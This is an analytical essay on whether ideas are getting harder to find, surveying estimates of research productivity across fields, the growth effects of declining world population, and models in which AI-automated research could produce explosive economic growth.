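For the whole American economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017 working paper) measures research output by TFP growth and research input by investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but includes software, books and films. It reports that the effective number of researchers has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has fallen by slightly less than half. Research productivity has therefore fallen about 41-fold.

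These totals could be misleading if the extra researchers are spread over more and more products, as second-wave models assume. The study therefore repeats the calculation for individual fields, where output can often be measured in physical units.

The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, or around 35% growth a year. Keeping that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research productivity for seeds fell about 5% a year. In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend from 1970, although research effort rose ninefold. Drug research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 and then partly recovered.

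Ideas did not get steadily harder to find in every field. The productivity of cancer research, measured by how much deaths fell for each scientific publication or clinical trial, rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then declined.

The study also covers publicly traded American firms since 1980, measuring output as growth in sales, stock-market value or employment. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of them, by roughly 10% a year on average. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because many firms go public while they are growing quickly and slow down as they mature. That would look like falling research productivity even if ideas were not getting harder to find.

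### From research productivity to β

If researchers never duplicate each other's work, the idea production function implies that research productivity falls by β% for every 1% rise in technology. So

β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

For the whole economy, research productivity fell about 5% a year while TFP grew about 1.5% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a β of a little over 3. The estimate is 3.1 in the published article and 3.4 in the working paper. For chips, the corresponding rates are 7% and 35%, so β is 0.2.

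| Field | Period | β | Research needed for the same growth rate after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 3.1 | 9 times |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 23 to 147 times |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 14 to 79 times |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 13 to 111 times |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | −0.9 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 6 times |
| Publicly traded firms | Since 1980 | 0.9 to 1.8 | 2 to 3.5 times |
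| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |

The higher figure for each crop counts only research on better seeds, and the lower one also counts research on protecting plants. For cotton, ideas got harder to find by one measure and easier to find by the other.

Chips are the famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but they have the lowest β in the table because chip density improved so quickly. It doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, an improvement of around two-million-fold, while research rose 18-fold. That works out to only about 15% more research per doubling. TFP growing at 1.5% a year takes 46 years to double, and that doubling multiplies the research needed by about nine.

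Research productivity in chips fell quickly because research expanded quickly. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research expanded because so many industries use computers, and demand for better chips grew fast enough to make ever larger research teams worth paying for.

The size of β also depends on the unit of measurement. Chip density is the number of transistors per unit of area. An engineer who measured progress by the width of a transistor instead would find half the growth rate and a β of 0.4 for the same chips and research. Comparisons of β between fields are therefore rough, and a low β for chips doesn't mean that doubling chip density is worth as much as doubling the whole economy's productivity.

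If researchers do duplicate each other's work, the calculation gives β/λ instead of β. The research that steady growth requires depends only on r, the inverse of β/λ, so it can be calculated without knowing β and λ separately. For the whole economy, r is 1/3.1, or 0.32, the value in the earlier worked example. If λ were 0.75, β would be 2.3, but r would still be 0.32.

### Is productivity growth a fair count of ideas?

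TFP is an indirect way to count ideas. Bloom and colleagues call their definition of an idea convenient, and say a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

TFP is an imperfect measure of technology, so the estimate of β could be too low or too high. Some TFP growth comes from better allocation of workers rather than new ideas, which would make β higher than 3.1. But official statistics may also miss improvements in product quality, in which case technology grew faster than measured and β is lower.

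The second error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. With research input growing 4.3% a year, β would be 1 only if technology had also grown 4.3% a year, nearly three times the measured rate, for some eighty years. The studies of chips and crops don't use TFP, and nearly all of them show research productivity falling. Mismeasured TFP could easily change the estimate for the whole economy, but it is unlikely to be why ideas appear to be getting harder to find.

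### More patents but less growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) raises a more serious objection. Bloom and colleagues compare research inputs with growth and attribute any widening gap to β. But research may be producing as many ideas as ever while something else prevents those ideas from raising growth.

To separate these possibilities, Fort and colleagues used patents to measure ideas. They matched American patents with Census records on private firms from 1977 to 2021, then estimated the relationships from research to patents and from patents to growth.

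Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose over the period. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 1% more on research got 0.26% more patents, and by the mid-2010s it got 0.48% more. Counting only citations by other firms, or only the most novel patents, gave broadly similar results. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken. But the part of firms' growth not explained by their own patents declined, especially after 2002.

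Older studies found that patents per researcher were falling, one of the original reasons to think ideas were getting harder to find. Fort and colleagues find the same pattern in plain patent counts for publicly traded firms, but not for all firms. Publicly traded firms' share of patents fell from 63% to 55%, so a sample limited to them misses a growing part of American invention.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas too. Firms keep some inventions secret, and the ideas that matter most for growth may never become patents. Firms may also have started to patent smaller ideas, though the steady link between patents and growth is some evidence against this.

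A deeper problem is that it's unclear how much one patent adds to technology. If each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage, then a rise in patents per researcher is direct evidence against a positive β. But a patent may instead add a fixed amount of technology. In that case, the idea production function implies that patents per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), which rises with technology for any β below 1. For example, if β is 0.5 and technology quadruples, each researcher produces twice as many patents, but percentage growth per researcher halves. If patents work this way, the findings are evidence against a β above 1, but they are consistent with ideas getting harder to find in the sense that matters for growth.

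Whether other factors explain the lack of faster growth also depends on how much growth they would have had to offset. In Fort and colleagues' data, research input has tripled since the late 1970s while growth has stayed roughly flat. If β were zero and researchers never duplicated each other's work, growth should have tripled too, from 2% to 6% a year. It is hard to believe that regulation, weaker competition or anything else lowered annual growth by 4 percentage points. But if duplication in the whole economy is as strong as the firm-level figures of 0.26 and 0.48 suggest, tripling research would have raised growth only to between 2.7% and 3.4%, a gain that other factors could more plausibly have offset.

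Firms' motives may explain part of the gap. Bloom and colleagues mention that established companies may be doing more research to defend their market position, which takes up researchers' time without adding much to growth.

If these other causes are permanent, the low historical return to research is still the right number to use in a forecast. If they can be reversed, r is higher than 0.32 and future research could achieve more than the record suggests.

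### Less able researchers, or more expensive ones?

Research productivity could also fall because a growing research sector hires less able people. In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) examined this using a model of how workers choose between research and other jobs, and data on earnings in both. They found that a large fall in researchers' average ability accounted for a substantial part of the decline in research productivity.

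This effect is temporary, because average ability falls only while research takes a rising share of workers. The historical record therefore makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that the measured number of researchers grows 4.3% a year while their average ability falls 1% a year. The true research input then grows 3.3% a year. With TFP growing 1.5% a year, β is 2.2 instead of 2.9.

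Dividing research spending by wages partly corrects for a decline in researchers' average ability, since less able researchers are usually paid less. But as more people have gone to college, the average graduate may also have become less able. The wage of a graduate of constant ability would then have risen faster than the average graduate's wage, and dividing by the average wage would overstate the growth of research.

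The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) allowed for this by adding 1 percentage point a year to wage growth. This lowered the estimate of β for the whole economy to 2.5 and left the estimate for chips at 0.2. Dividing by GDP per person instead of wages gave 2.6 and 0.2. This correction partly overlaps with Ekerdt and Wu's, so it would be wrong to apply both in full.

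Fort and colleagues instead divided research spending by consumer prices, arguing that higher wages partly reflect greater skill. The choice makes a big difference over long periods. If an economy with a constant population always spends 3% of its GDP on research, and wages rise 2% a year faster than prices, the number of researchers it can hire never changes, but its research spending, adjusted for consumer prices, grows 2% a year. Wages are the better choice if research consists mainly of people's time, while consumer prices are better if it consists mainly of goods or if researchers are paid more because they have become more able.

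Adjusting research spending for inflation with consumer prices would usually make measured research input grow faster, which would raise the estimate of β for the whole economy. This adjustment also makes Fort and colleagues' own result more striking, because patents kept up even with the faster-growing measure.

Most of the well-supported corrections suggest a β somewhat below 3.1, and a range of about 0.3 to 0.5 for r in the whole economy seems reasonable. At an r of 0.4, income growth of 2% a year requires research input to grow 3% a year. That is a 19-fold rise over a century, compared with 40-fold at an r of 0.32.

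### Software

AI research consists largely of improving software, so the returns to this work are especially relevant to a century in which AI may do much of the research. Researchers usually measure progress by how much less computing power a program needs for the same performance. Efficiency doubles when the computing power needed halves.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess. Ho and Whitfill (2025) found higher values in AI, 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated 1.2 for computer vision. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a newer estimate and compares the earlier ones.

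| Estimate | Type of software | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI systems at fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

If there is no duplication, an r near 1 corresponds to a β near 1. This means software research has much better returns than research in the economy as a whole but worse returns than chip research, though the same caution about units applies. Whether r is above or below 1 matters in models of explosive growth, and most of these ranges include values on both sides of 1.

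Tadepalli divides the growth in the efficiency of AI systems by the growth in staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and staff numbers about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings, which gives a ratio of 1.07. The ratio is uncertain because sources disagree widely about the growth in efficiency, though the growth in staff is fairly well known.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reached a similar figure when they counted computing power as well as staff as research input. They assumed that efficiency and research input both triple each year, so r equals 1. But the estimates of efficiency growth they collected for the most advanced models range from 2.5-fold a year, for the main stage of training alone, to 10-fold for all improvements. If research input triples each year, r could be anywhere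 from 0.8 to 2.1.

The true figure may be lower, because some software improvements seem to work well only on large computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year for small AI models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Part of the apparent return to software research may therefore depend on rapid hardware growth, and would shrink if that growth stopped.

AI systems also already do some of the research, which staff counts leave out. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for its own coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI is doing a growing share of the work, total research input is growing faster than staff numbers, so dividing by staff growth alone overstates r.

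Measuring research input by spending, as Bloom and colleagues did for most fields, raises another difficulty for AI. AI companies spend their research budgets on both people and computers, and wages rise while the price of computing falls quickly. Cunningham and colleagues note that no standard price index fits this combination. Estimates of how fast research input grows therefore depend on the weights given to wages and computing prices, and the companies publish little about how they divide their spending.

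### Would the estimates hold for AI researchers?

All of these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research. Applying them to AI means assuming that an additional unit of AI research has the same effect as an additional unit of human research. Cunningham and colleagues explicitly make this assumption to use historical data, but warn that economists do not have a good understanding of how people and AI systems differ as researchers.

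Some of the problems that have reduced the returns to human research would not affect AI. Ekerdt and Wu found that expanding research means hiring less able people, which would explain part of the historical decline. Copies of an AI model are all equally able, so the returns to adding AI researchers could be higher than we would expect from the human record.

Human researchers also have to learn more than they used to before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting older at their first patent and working in larger teams. He attributed both trends to the growing amount of knowledge needed to reach the frontier of a field. An AI model needs to learn that knowledge only once, and every copy then has it. To the extent that longer education explains why ideas have become harder for people to find, r should again be higher for AI.

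Duplication could have the opposite effect. People bring different training, experience and hunches to a problem, whereas copies of the same model may tend to try the same things, so a thousand identical researchers could achieve less than a thousand different ones. Better coordination might compensate, since AI systems can share results almost instantly, but we can't tell from historical data on human researchers which effect would be larger.

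The usual equation also assumes that enough less able researchers can replace a more able one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. If AI systems are weaker than the best human researchers at essential parts of the work, adding millions of copies will achieve less than the historical r implies. If they become better than any human researcher, the historical r could be too low, because past growth in research came mostly from adding people of ordinary human ability.

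Research also requires equipment and experiments. When human research grew, laboratories, instruments and computers usually grew with it. Estimates based on research spending include much of that equipment, but estimates based only on staff numbers attribute the equipment's contribution to researchers. AI could increase the amount of thinking much faster than the number of experiments, in which case r would be lower than the staff-based estimates.

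The size of this problem varies between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up research most where reasoning or simulation is enough, as in mathematics and computer science, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. This seems right, so no single correction will convert estimates based on human researchers into estimates for AI. The historical r may be too low for software and is more likely to be too high for medicines.

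Finally, AI research might advance technology far beyond the range in which anyone has measured β. American TFP rose only about 3.5-fold between 1930 and 2015, less than two doublings, so the whole-economy estimate gives little evidence about whether the fifth or tenth doubling would be equally difficult. Chips improved at a fairly steady pace through 21 doublings, but cancer research first became more productive and then less so. Some software has a definite limit. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, so further research can at most double its speed.

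## What happens if research stays human

If people continue to do nearly all the research, another century of 2% growth requires research input to grow about 40-fold. The case for stagnation is that research input won't grow nearly that much, because the population will probably start to fall within a few decades.

### An empty planet or an expanding one

Most growth models assume a constant or growing population. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) works out what these models imply if the population shrinks.

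Suppose the population falls 1% a year forever and research falls with it. The first year brings one year of research at today's level, the second 0.99, the third 0.98, and so on. However long this continues, the total never exceeds 100 years' worth. In these models a limited total of research can only raise technology to a limited level, so income approaches a ceiling while the population dwindles. Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. If research efforts do not duplicate each other, the ceiling is

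highest income ever reached = today's income × (1 + g / (γ × η))^γ

where g is today's growth rate of income, η is the yearly fall in population and γ is the returns to research measured in income. With g and η both at 1% and γ at one-third, income ends up only 59% higher than today. Jones also runs the calculation for Romer's model, in which ideas do not get harder to find. Income still stops growing, but at 2.7 times today's level.

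A constant population is a different case. It keeps adding research every year, so income rises without any ceiling, although more and more slowly.

Jones then lets people choose how many children to have. Parents consider their own enjoyment of their children but not the ideas those children may give to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. In his main example, the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, while growth of 1.16% would be best for society. A government that closed this gap, for instance by subsidising parenthood, would put the economy on a path where population and income both grow forever, which Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos.

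Which of the two futures a society gets depends on when it tries to raise its birth rate. If it waits until technology is growing less than 0.1% a year, the Empty Planet becomes the best outcome, even for a government that cares about future ideas. By then the stock of knowledge is so large relative to the population that another child adds almost nothing to it, so having more children is no longer worthwhile.

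This trap is a long way off. In Jones's equations, an economy whose technology grows 1.3% a year today would take about 250 years to reach the threshold. Even in the happier future, income grows only 0.43% a year, which is stagnation by the working definition, and people spend 46% of their time producing, raising and educating children, compared with 12.5% now. Better family policy could prevent growth from ending altogether, but in this model it can't restore 2% growth.

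Jones says the results are not a forecast. Longer lives could offset low birth rates, groups that have many children could come to make up more of the population, and AI could do the work of the missing researchers. A shrinking population leaves more machines and buildings for each person, but this would not raise income indefinitely, because the population would have to shrink faster than capital wears out. Capital loses at least 3% to 5% of its value a year, and populations rarely shrink by more than 1% a year.

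### How soon the world's population will shrink

The number of researchers worldwide matters more than the number in any one country, because ideas cross borders. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* projects that world population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. It puts the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. Women now have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990. In more than half of countries, the average is below 2.1, the level that keeps a population constant in the long run without migration.

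The decline may be faster than this. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated in August 2026 that global fertility is probably already below replacement. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects. In 37 countries with recent data, births were 9.3% below the UN's projections. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also found that 219 of 236 countries each had their own downward trend, and that none of these trends was levelling off.

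Governments have had little success in reversing such trends. Singapore has committed nearly $5.5 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year, but its fertility rate fell from 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.87 in 2025. South Korea's rate has risen for two years but is still only around 0.8.

The population may not level off after its peak. *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from IIASA, an international institute near Vienna, describes projections to 2300 by its researcher Samir KC. In the central scenario, which assumes that fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman, the world has 4.2 billion people in 2300. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion, so projections that far ahead mostly reflect the assumed fertility rate.

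### A century of research at today's level

A simple calculation shows how quickly growth would fade. Suppose research input stopped growing today and stayed at its present level. The idea production function then gives

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + β × g₀ × t)

where g₀ is the growth rate of technology today and t is the number of years from now. Take g₀ as 1.3% a year and β as 3.1, the estimate for the whole American economy. The product β × g₀ is about 0.04, so the bottom of the fraction reaches 2, and growth has halved, after 25 years. After 100 years it reaches 5.03, and technology is growing 0.26% a year.

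With a labour share of 0.6, income growth starts at about 2.2% a year, drops below 1% after 29 years and ends the century at 0.43%. Income is then about 2.4 times today's level.

The same method works when research input grows or shrinks steadily:

| Research input | Income after 100 years | Average growth a year | Growth in the last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 1% a year | 3.0 times | 1.12% | 0.74% |
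| Stays at today's level | 2.4 times | 0.87% | 0.43% |
| Shrinks 1% a year | 2.0 times | 0.68% | 0.22% |

The average is just below the 1% boundary in the second and third cases. A slightly lower β raises the second case above it. With β at 2.5, research at today's level gives average growth of 0.97%, and with β at 2 it gives 1.07%. Both values of β are consistent with the evidence on how fast ideas get harder to find.

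Income growth also slows far more when research stops expanding than it does from any shrinkage that may follow. Holding research input level, rather than growing it 4% a year, cuts average income growth from about 2.2% to 0.87%. Shrinking it by 1% a year takes off only another 0.2 points. For the same reason, the timing of the peak in world population hardly affects growth this century. If research input followed the UN's population path, and population stayed level after 2100, income would grow about 0.94% a year on average. If population instead peaked at 9 billion in 2056 and then fell 0.5% a year, the average would be about 0.85%. The effects of low birth rates build up over several centuries.

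The calculation is optimistic on one point. It assumes that all of today's growth comes from research, which supplied only about half of American growth in Jones's accounting. Suppose ideas now add 1% a year to incomes and the other sources of growth, such as longer schooling, have run out. With Jones's returns of one-third, research at today's level would then make people only 59% richer over the century, an average of 0.46% a year. This is the most pessimistic reading of the evidence that still seems reasonable, and it is probably too pessimistic, because the other sources are more likely to fade gradually than to stop at once.

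### Have low birth rates slowed growth so far?

The past seventy years offer some evidence that fewer births don't slow growth. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared birth rates with later economic performance across countries and across local labour markets in the United States. A country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher GDP per working-age adult in 2020, according to *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a summary by NBER, which published the study. TFP also grew faster where birth rates were lower.

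Acemoglu and his co-authors think that a shortage of young workers pushes firms to develop and adopt labour-saving machines. Countries and regions with fewer births produced more patents for such technology and shifted towards high-tech industries.

Deaths in the Second World War provide a way to separate the effect of having fewer young workers from that of having fewer people overall. Military deaths fell mainly on young men, whereas civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age structure much. According to MIT's account of the study, GDP per person was later higher in countries with more military deaths and lower in those with more civilian deaths. The civilian result fits Jones's view better than the headline finding does, because it suggests that a smaller population in itself makes people poorer.

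The economics blogger Noah Smith points out that the result for countries loses statistical significance once the study controls for education, urbanisation and region. The result for American labour markets holds up better, but talented people and research-based industries moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco after 1970, which could explain why wages grew faster there. Smith also quotes Fernández-Villaverde's objection that the data include no birth rates close to today's lowest. After a century, a population shrinks to about 40% of its size at 1.56 children per woman, and to about 3.5% at 0.75.

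The study has an even bigger limitation for the question of long-run growth: it compares places that all draw on the same worldwide stock of ideas. A country with few children can buy robots that engineers elsewhere designed, so no comparison between countries can show what would happen if the number of engineers fell everywhere. The findings are a good reason to doubt that ageing countries will fall behind younger ones, but they do little to weaken Jones's argument about the whole world.

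### Fading inventions, ageing workers and constant steps

Three other arguments for slow growth do not depend on a shrinking population. The best known comes from the economist Robert Gordon, whose 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* describes how American output surged in the decades after the Civil War and how that surge later faded. strategy+business' *The upside of slow growth* calls him a standard-bearer for those who think the American economy's best days are over. Gordon argues that the period's great inventions, such as electric light, running water and the car, changed life in ways that can happen only once. For example, a house gets connected to the water supply once, and later improvements to the taps matter much less.

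If recent inventions add less to productivity than electricity did, though, the estimates of β already include that effect, because they compare research effort with the productivity growth that followed. Gordon's argument is therefore mostly an explanation of why ideas have become harder to find, and adding it to a forecast based on β would count the same slowdown twice. His argument could still justify a more pessimistic forecast if the next century's inventions are even less useful than this trend implies. That is hard to predict, just as few people in 1870 could have listed the inventions of the following fifty years.

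Dietrich Vollrath, another economist, argues in *Fully Grown* (2020) that the recent slowdown in American growth was mostly a result of success. Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, gives Vollrath's preferred breakdown of a fall of 1.25 percentage points a year:

| Cause | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Slower growth of human capital (the number of workers and their skills) | 0.80 |
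| Spending shifting from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Less movement of workers and firms to more productive uses | 0.15 |
| Fewer people moving to other parts of the country | 0.10 |

The largest item mainly reflects the baby boom. Vollrath's *Slow economic growth is a sign of success* (LSE, 2020) describes how a large, well-educated generation gave growth a one-time boost when it entered the workforce, which then faded as families had fewer children.

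This account gives only weak support for permanent stagnation, because technology may not have slowed down. Losing the baby boom's contribution lowered growth compared with the late twentieth century, but that loss cannot happen again. Ageing could still slow growth. If the share of Americans in work fell from 62% to 50% over the next century, income per person would grow about 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly. That effect is noticeable, but much smaller than the effect of research input ceasing to grow.

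Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, questions whether technology grows exponentially. He finds that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If TFP starts at 100 and gains 1.3 points a year, it grows 1.3% in the first year but only 0.65% a year by the time it has doubled. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) tested this formally. American data favoured constant amounts over constant percentages even when the test started from a strong presumption against constant amounts, and TFP in other countries fitted the same pattern.

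The growth rate therefore tends towards zero in the very long run, but Philippon's pattern, taken at face value, implies moderate growth for this century. With TFP rising from 100 to 230 over the next hundred years and a labour share of 0.6, income would end up about four times as high, which is average growth of 1.4% a year.

It is less clear whether the pattern will continue. Constant yearly gains have coincided with a research effort that grew by about 4% a year. If research effort stopped growing and β is above 1, the yearly gains would start to shrink. They could also become larger. In Philippon's long-run series, the size of the yearly gains changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, so a linear trend is a good guide only until the next change.

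### Where more human researchers could come from

Research input can grow for a long time after population stops growing. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, from For Our Posterity, quotes Jones asking how many talented researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. There is no good count, so any estimate of how much human research could still expand depends on rough assumptions.

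At 4% growth a year, research input doubles in just under 18 years. A source that could double research input would therefore postpone the slowdown by about that long. The table gives a cautious and a generous guess for each source:

| Source | Cautious increase | Years gained | Generous increase | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher share of workers in research | 2 times | 18 | 5 times | 41 |
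| Researchers from poorer countries | 1.5 times | 10 | 3 times | 28 |
| Better education of researchers | 1.1 times | 2 | 1.25 times | 6 |
| Better use of talent | 1.2 times | 5 | 2 times | 18 |
| All four combined | 4 times | 35 | 38 times | 92 |

The first row assumes that about 2% of workers do research in a broad sense and that the share could rise to 4% or 10%. Even at 10%, nine in ten workers would still do other jobs, but the last people to move into research would probably be much less suited to it than the first.

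The generous figure for poorer countries assumes that a third of humanity now has about the same chance of becoming a researcher as people in rich countries, and that eventually everyone will. China has already used up part of this potential. The UN also projects that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). China would then need to more than double the share of its people in research just to keep the same number of researchers. India and Africa have more room to expand. But much of this potential depends on poor countries becoming richer, and people usually have fewer children as their countries become richer.

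More education would add little. Four more years of training, each raising a researcher's output by about 6%, would increase research input by roughly a quarter but would also shorten careers. Better use of talent could add more. The generous figure assumes that barriers such as discrimination now exclude half of the people who could do research. Some of these people live in poor countries, so the last row probably counts part of the gain twice.

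On the generous assumptions, human researchers alone could sustain close to 2% growth for most of the century. This requires everything to go well at once, and nearly all of the potential would be gone by the end. If research input instead rises only fourfold, at a steady pace over the century, income grows by about 1.2% a year on average. Even if the population halved over the same period, the average would be slightly above 1%.

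These figures again rest on the assumption that all of today's growth comes from research. If research supplies only half of it and the other sources have run out, a fourfold rise in research input gives income growth of 0.7% a year, and even a 38-fold rise gives only 1.2%. For income growth to average 1%, enough to avoid stagnation, research input would have to grow about 1.7-fold over a hundred years under the first assumption and about 20-fold under the second. The truth is probably somewhere in between, so a century of purely human research would put growth close to the boundary between stagnation and moderate growth, and well below the 2% that the richest economies have typically had.

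## How automated research could make growth explode

Growth fades in the models of human research because higher output doesn't increase the number of people. But a company that earns more can pay for more chips and run more copies of an AI model. If those copies can do research, higher output would again lead to more research, and the resulting ideas would raise output further. This would restore the loop that broke when birth rates fell, with AI systems in place of people.

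AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often words) a day. In tests that lasted up to eight hours, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on average. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ today. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction, and its estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than current ones.

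### What full automation would do

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the basic theory in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, machines take over tasks one by one, and the most dramatic results appear once every task is automated.

Suppose first that machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines. Output is then technology multiplied by capital, and a shortage of workers no longer limits what extra capital can produce. Say the economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of capital wears out each year, and each unit of capital produces 0.35 units of output a year. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.35 − 0.05, or 2% a year. Once technology has doubled, each unit produces 0.7 and capital grows 9% a year. After another doubling, it grows 23% a year. Steady technological progress is enough to keep the growth rate rising, although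 output stays finite at every date.

If machines also do all the research, the growing stock of capital makes technology advance faster, which in turn makes capital grow faster. Output then reaches infinity at a finite date, no matter how steeply ideas get harder to find, as long as β stays constant.

Tadepalli points out that Aghion, Jones and Jones stress full automation because fast progress on some tasks can't sustain overall growth while other essential tasks lag. Full automation is a demanding condition, and they left open how close today's economy might be to meeting it.

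In a 2021 study for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked whether economists had good reason to rule out explosive growth. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about a 50% chance by 2050, and 80% by 2100, of AI that makes the world economy grow 20% to 30% a year. If economics gave strong reason to expect growth of around 3% a year until 2100, her estimates had to be too high.

Davidson argued that the feedback loop between ideas and output explained the long acceleration in growth before 1880, so restoring it should be expected to cause another. Models built to explain the steady growth of the last century also tend to predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour very effectively. Even without these models, past increases in growth rates are evidence that growth could accelerate again. Davidson also weighed the objections that 30% annual growth is far outside anything observed,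 that no part of the economy has shown it yet, and that some tasks may resist automation. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was highly plausible too.

Those two conclusions are more compatible than they first appear. Both come from semi-endogenous growth models, but AI replaces human researchers in one case and people continue to do the research in the other. The 2021 study could not measure how much automation it takes to get from one outcome to the other.

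### A condition for partial automation

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive one. Their model includes the production of goods and three kinds of research, on software, on computer hardware, and on technology in the rest of the economy. Progress in one kind of research makes the others more productive. Growth is explosive if

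fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α) × βA) > 1

Each f is the fraction of tasks that AI performs in one area: production (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) or other research (A). Each β measures how steeply ideas get harder to find in one kind of research. In the last term, α is the share of output that goes to owners of capital, so 1−α is the labour share.

Tracing a 1% increase in AI labour through the economy is the easiest way to understand the terms. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how powerful each dollar's worth of chips is, and how much is spent on chips. A rise in any of these increases AI labour again.

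- In production, 1% more AI labour raises output by fY per cent once other capital has caught up, and the extra output pays for fY per cent more chips.
- In software research, it raises research input by fS per cent, which eventually makes software fS/βS per cent more efficient.
- In hardware research, it eventually makes chips fH/βH per cent better in the same way.
- In other research, it eventually raises technology by fA/βA per cent. Output rises by more than this because better technology also brings in more capital, hence the division by the labour share. The extra output again pays for chips.

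Adding up the four effects gives the size of the second round. If an initial 1% leads to more than another 1%, each round is bigger than the one before and the growth rate keeps rising. If it leads to less, the rounds shrink and the effect of the initial increase is limited. (This assumes that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. If they do, the returns to research, r, take the place of 1/β.)

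The estimates of β discussed earlier are about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. With those values and a labour share of 0.6, the sum works out as follows:

| Where AI does the work | Contribution if AI does every task | Automation needed with none elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 / 1 = 1 | About 100% |
| Hardware research | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 20% |
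| Other research | 1 / (0.6 × 3.1) = 0.54 | Not enough even at 100% |
| All four equally | 7.54 | 13% |

If AI did 13% of the tasks in every sector, the total would be 0.13 × 7.54, or 0.98, so growth becomes explosive just above 13%. At that point, people would still be doing about six of every seven tasks.

Hardware research makes up two-thirds of the total because chips have improved so much for each increase in research effort. Automating a fifth of hardware research would be enough on its own to make growth explode, whereas AI would have to do essentially all software research. Automating all research outside computing would not be enough by itself, because ideas there get harder to find too quickly. Each increase in AI labour would raise output by only about half as much.

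Under this condition, a small amount of automation in chip design and manufacturing research could matter as much as a large amount in software research. Most discussion of an AI-driven explosion is therefore probably somewhat too focused on software, although software research may well be the first kind that AI can do completely.

### How close doubling is to exploding

In one simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. With the values above, the sum is 0.05 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.03, or 1.33, and simulated output becomes infinite within six years.

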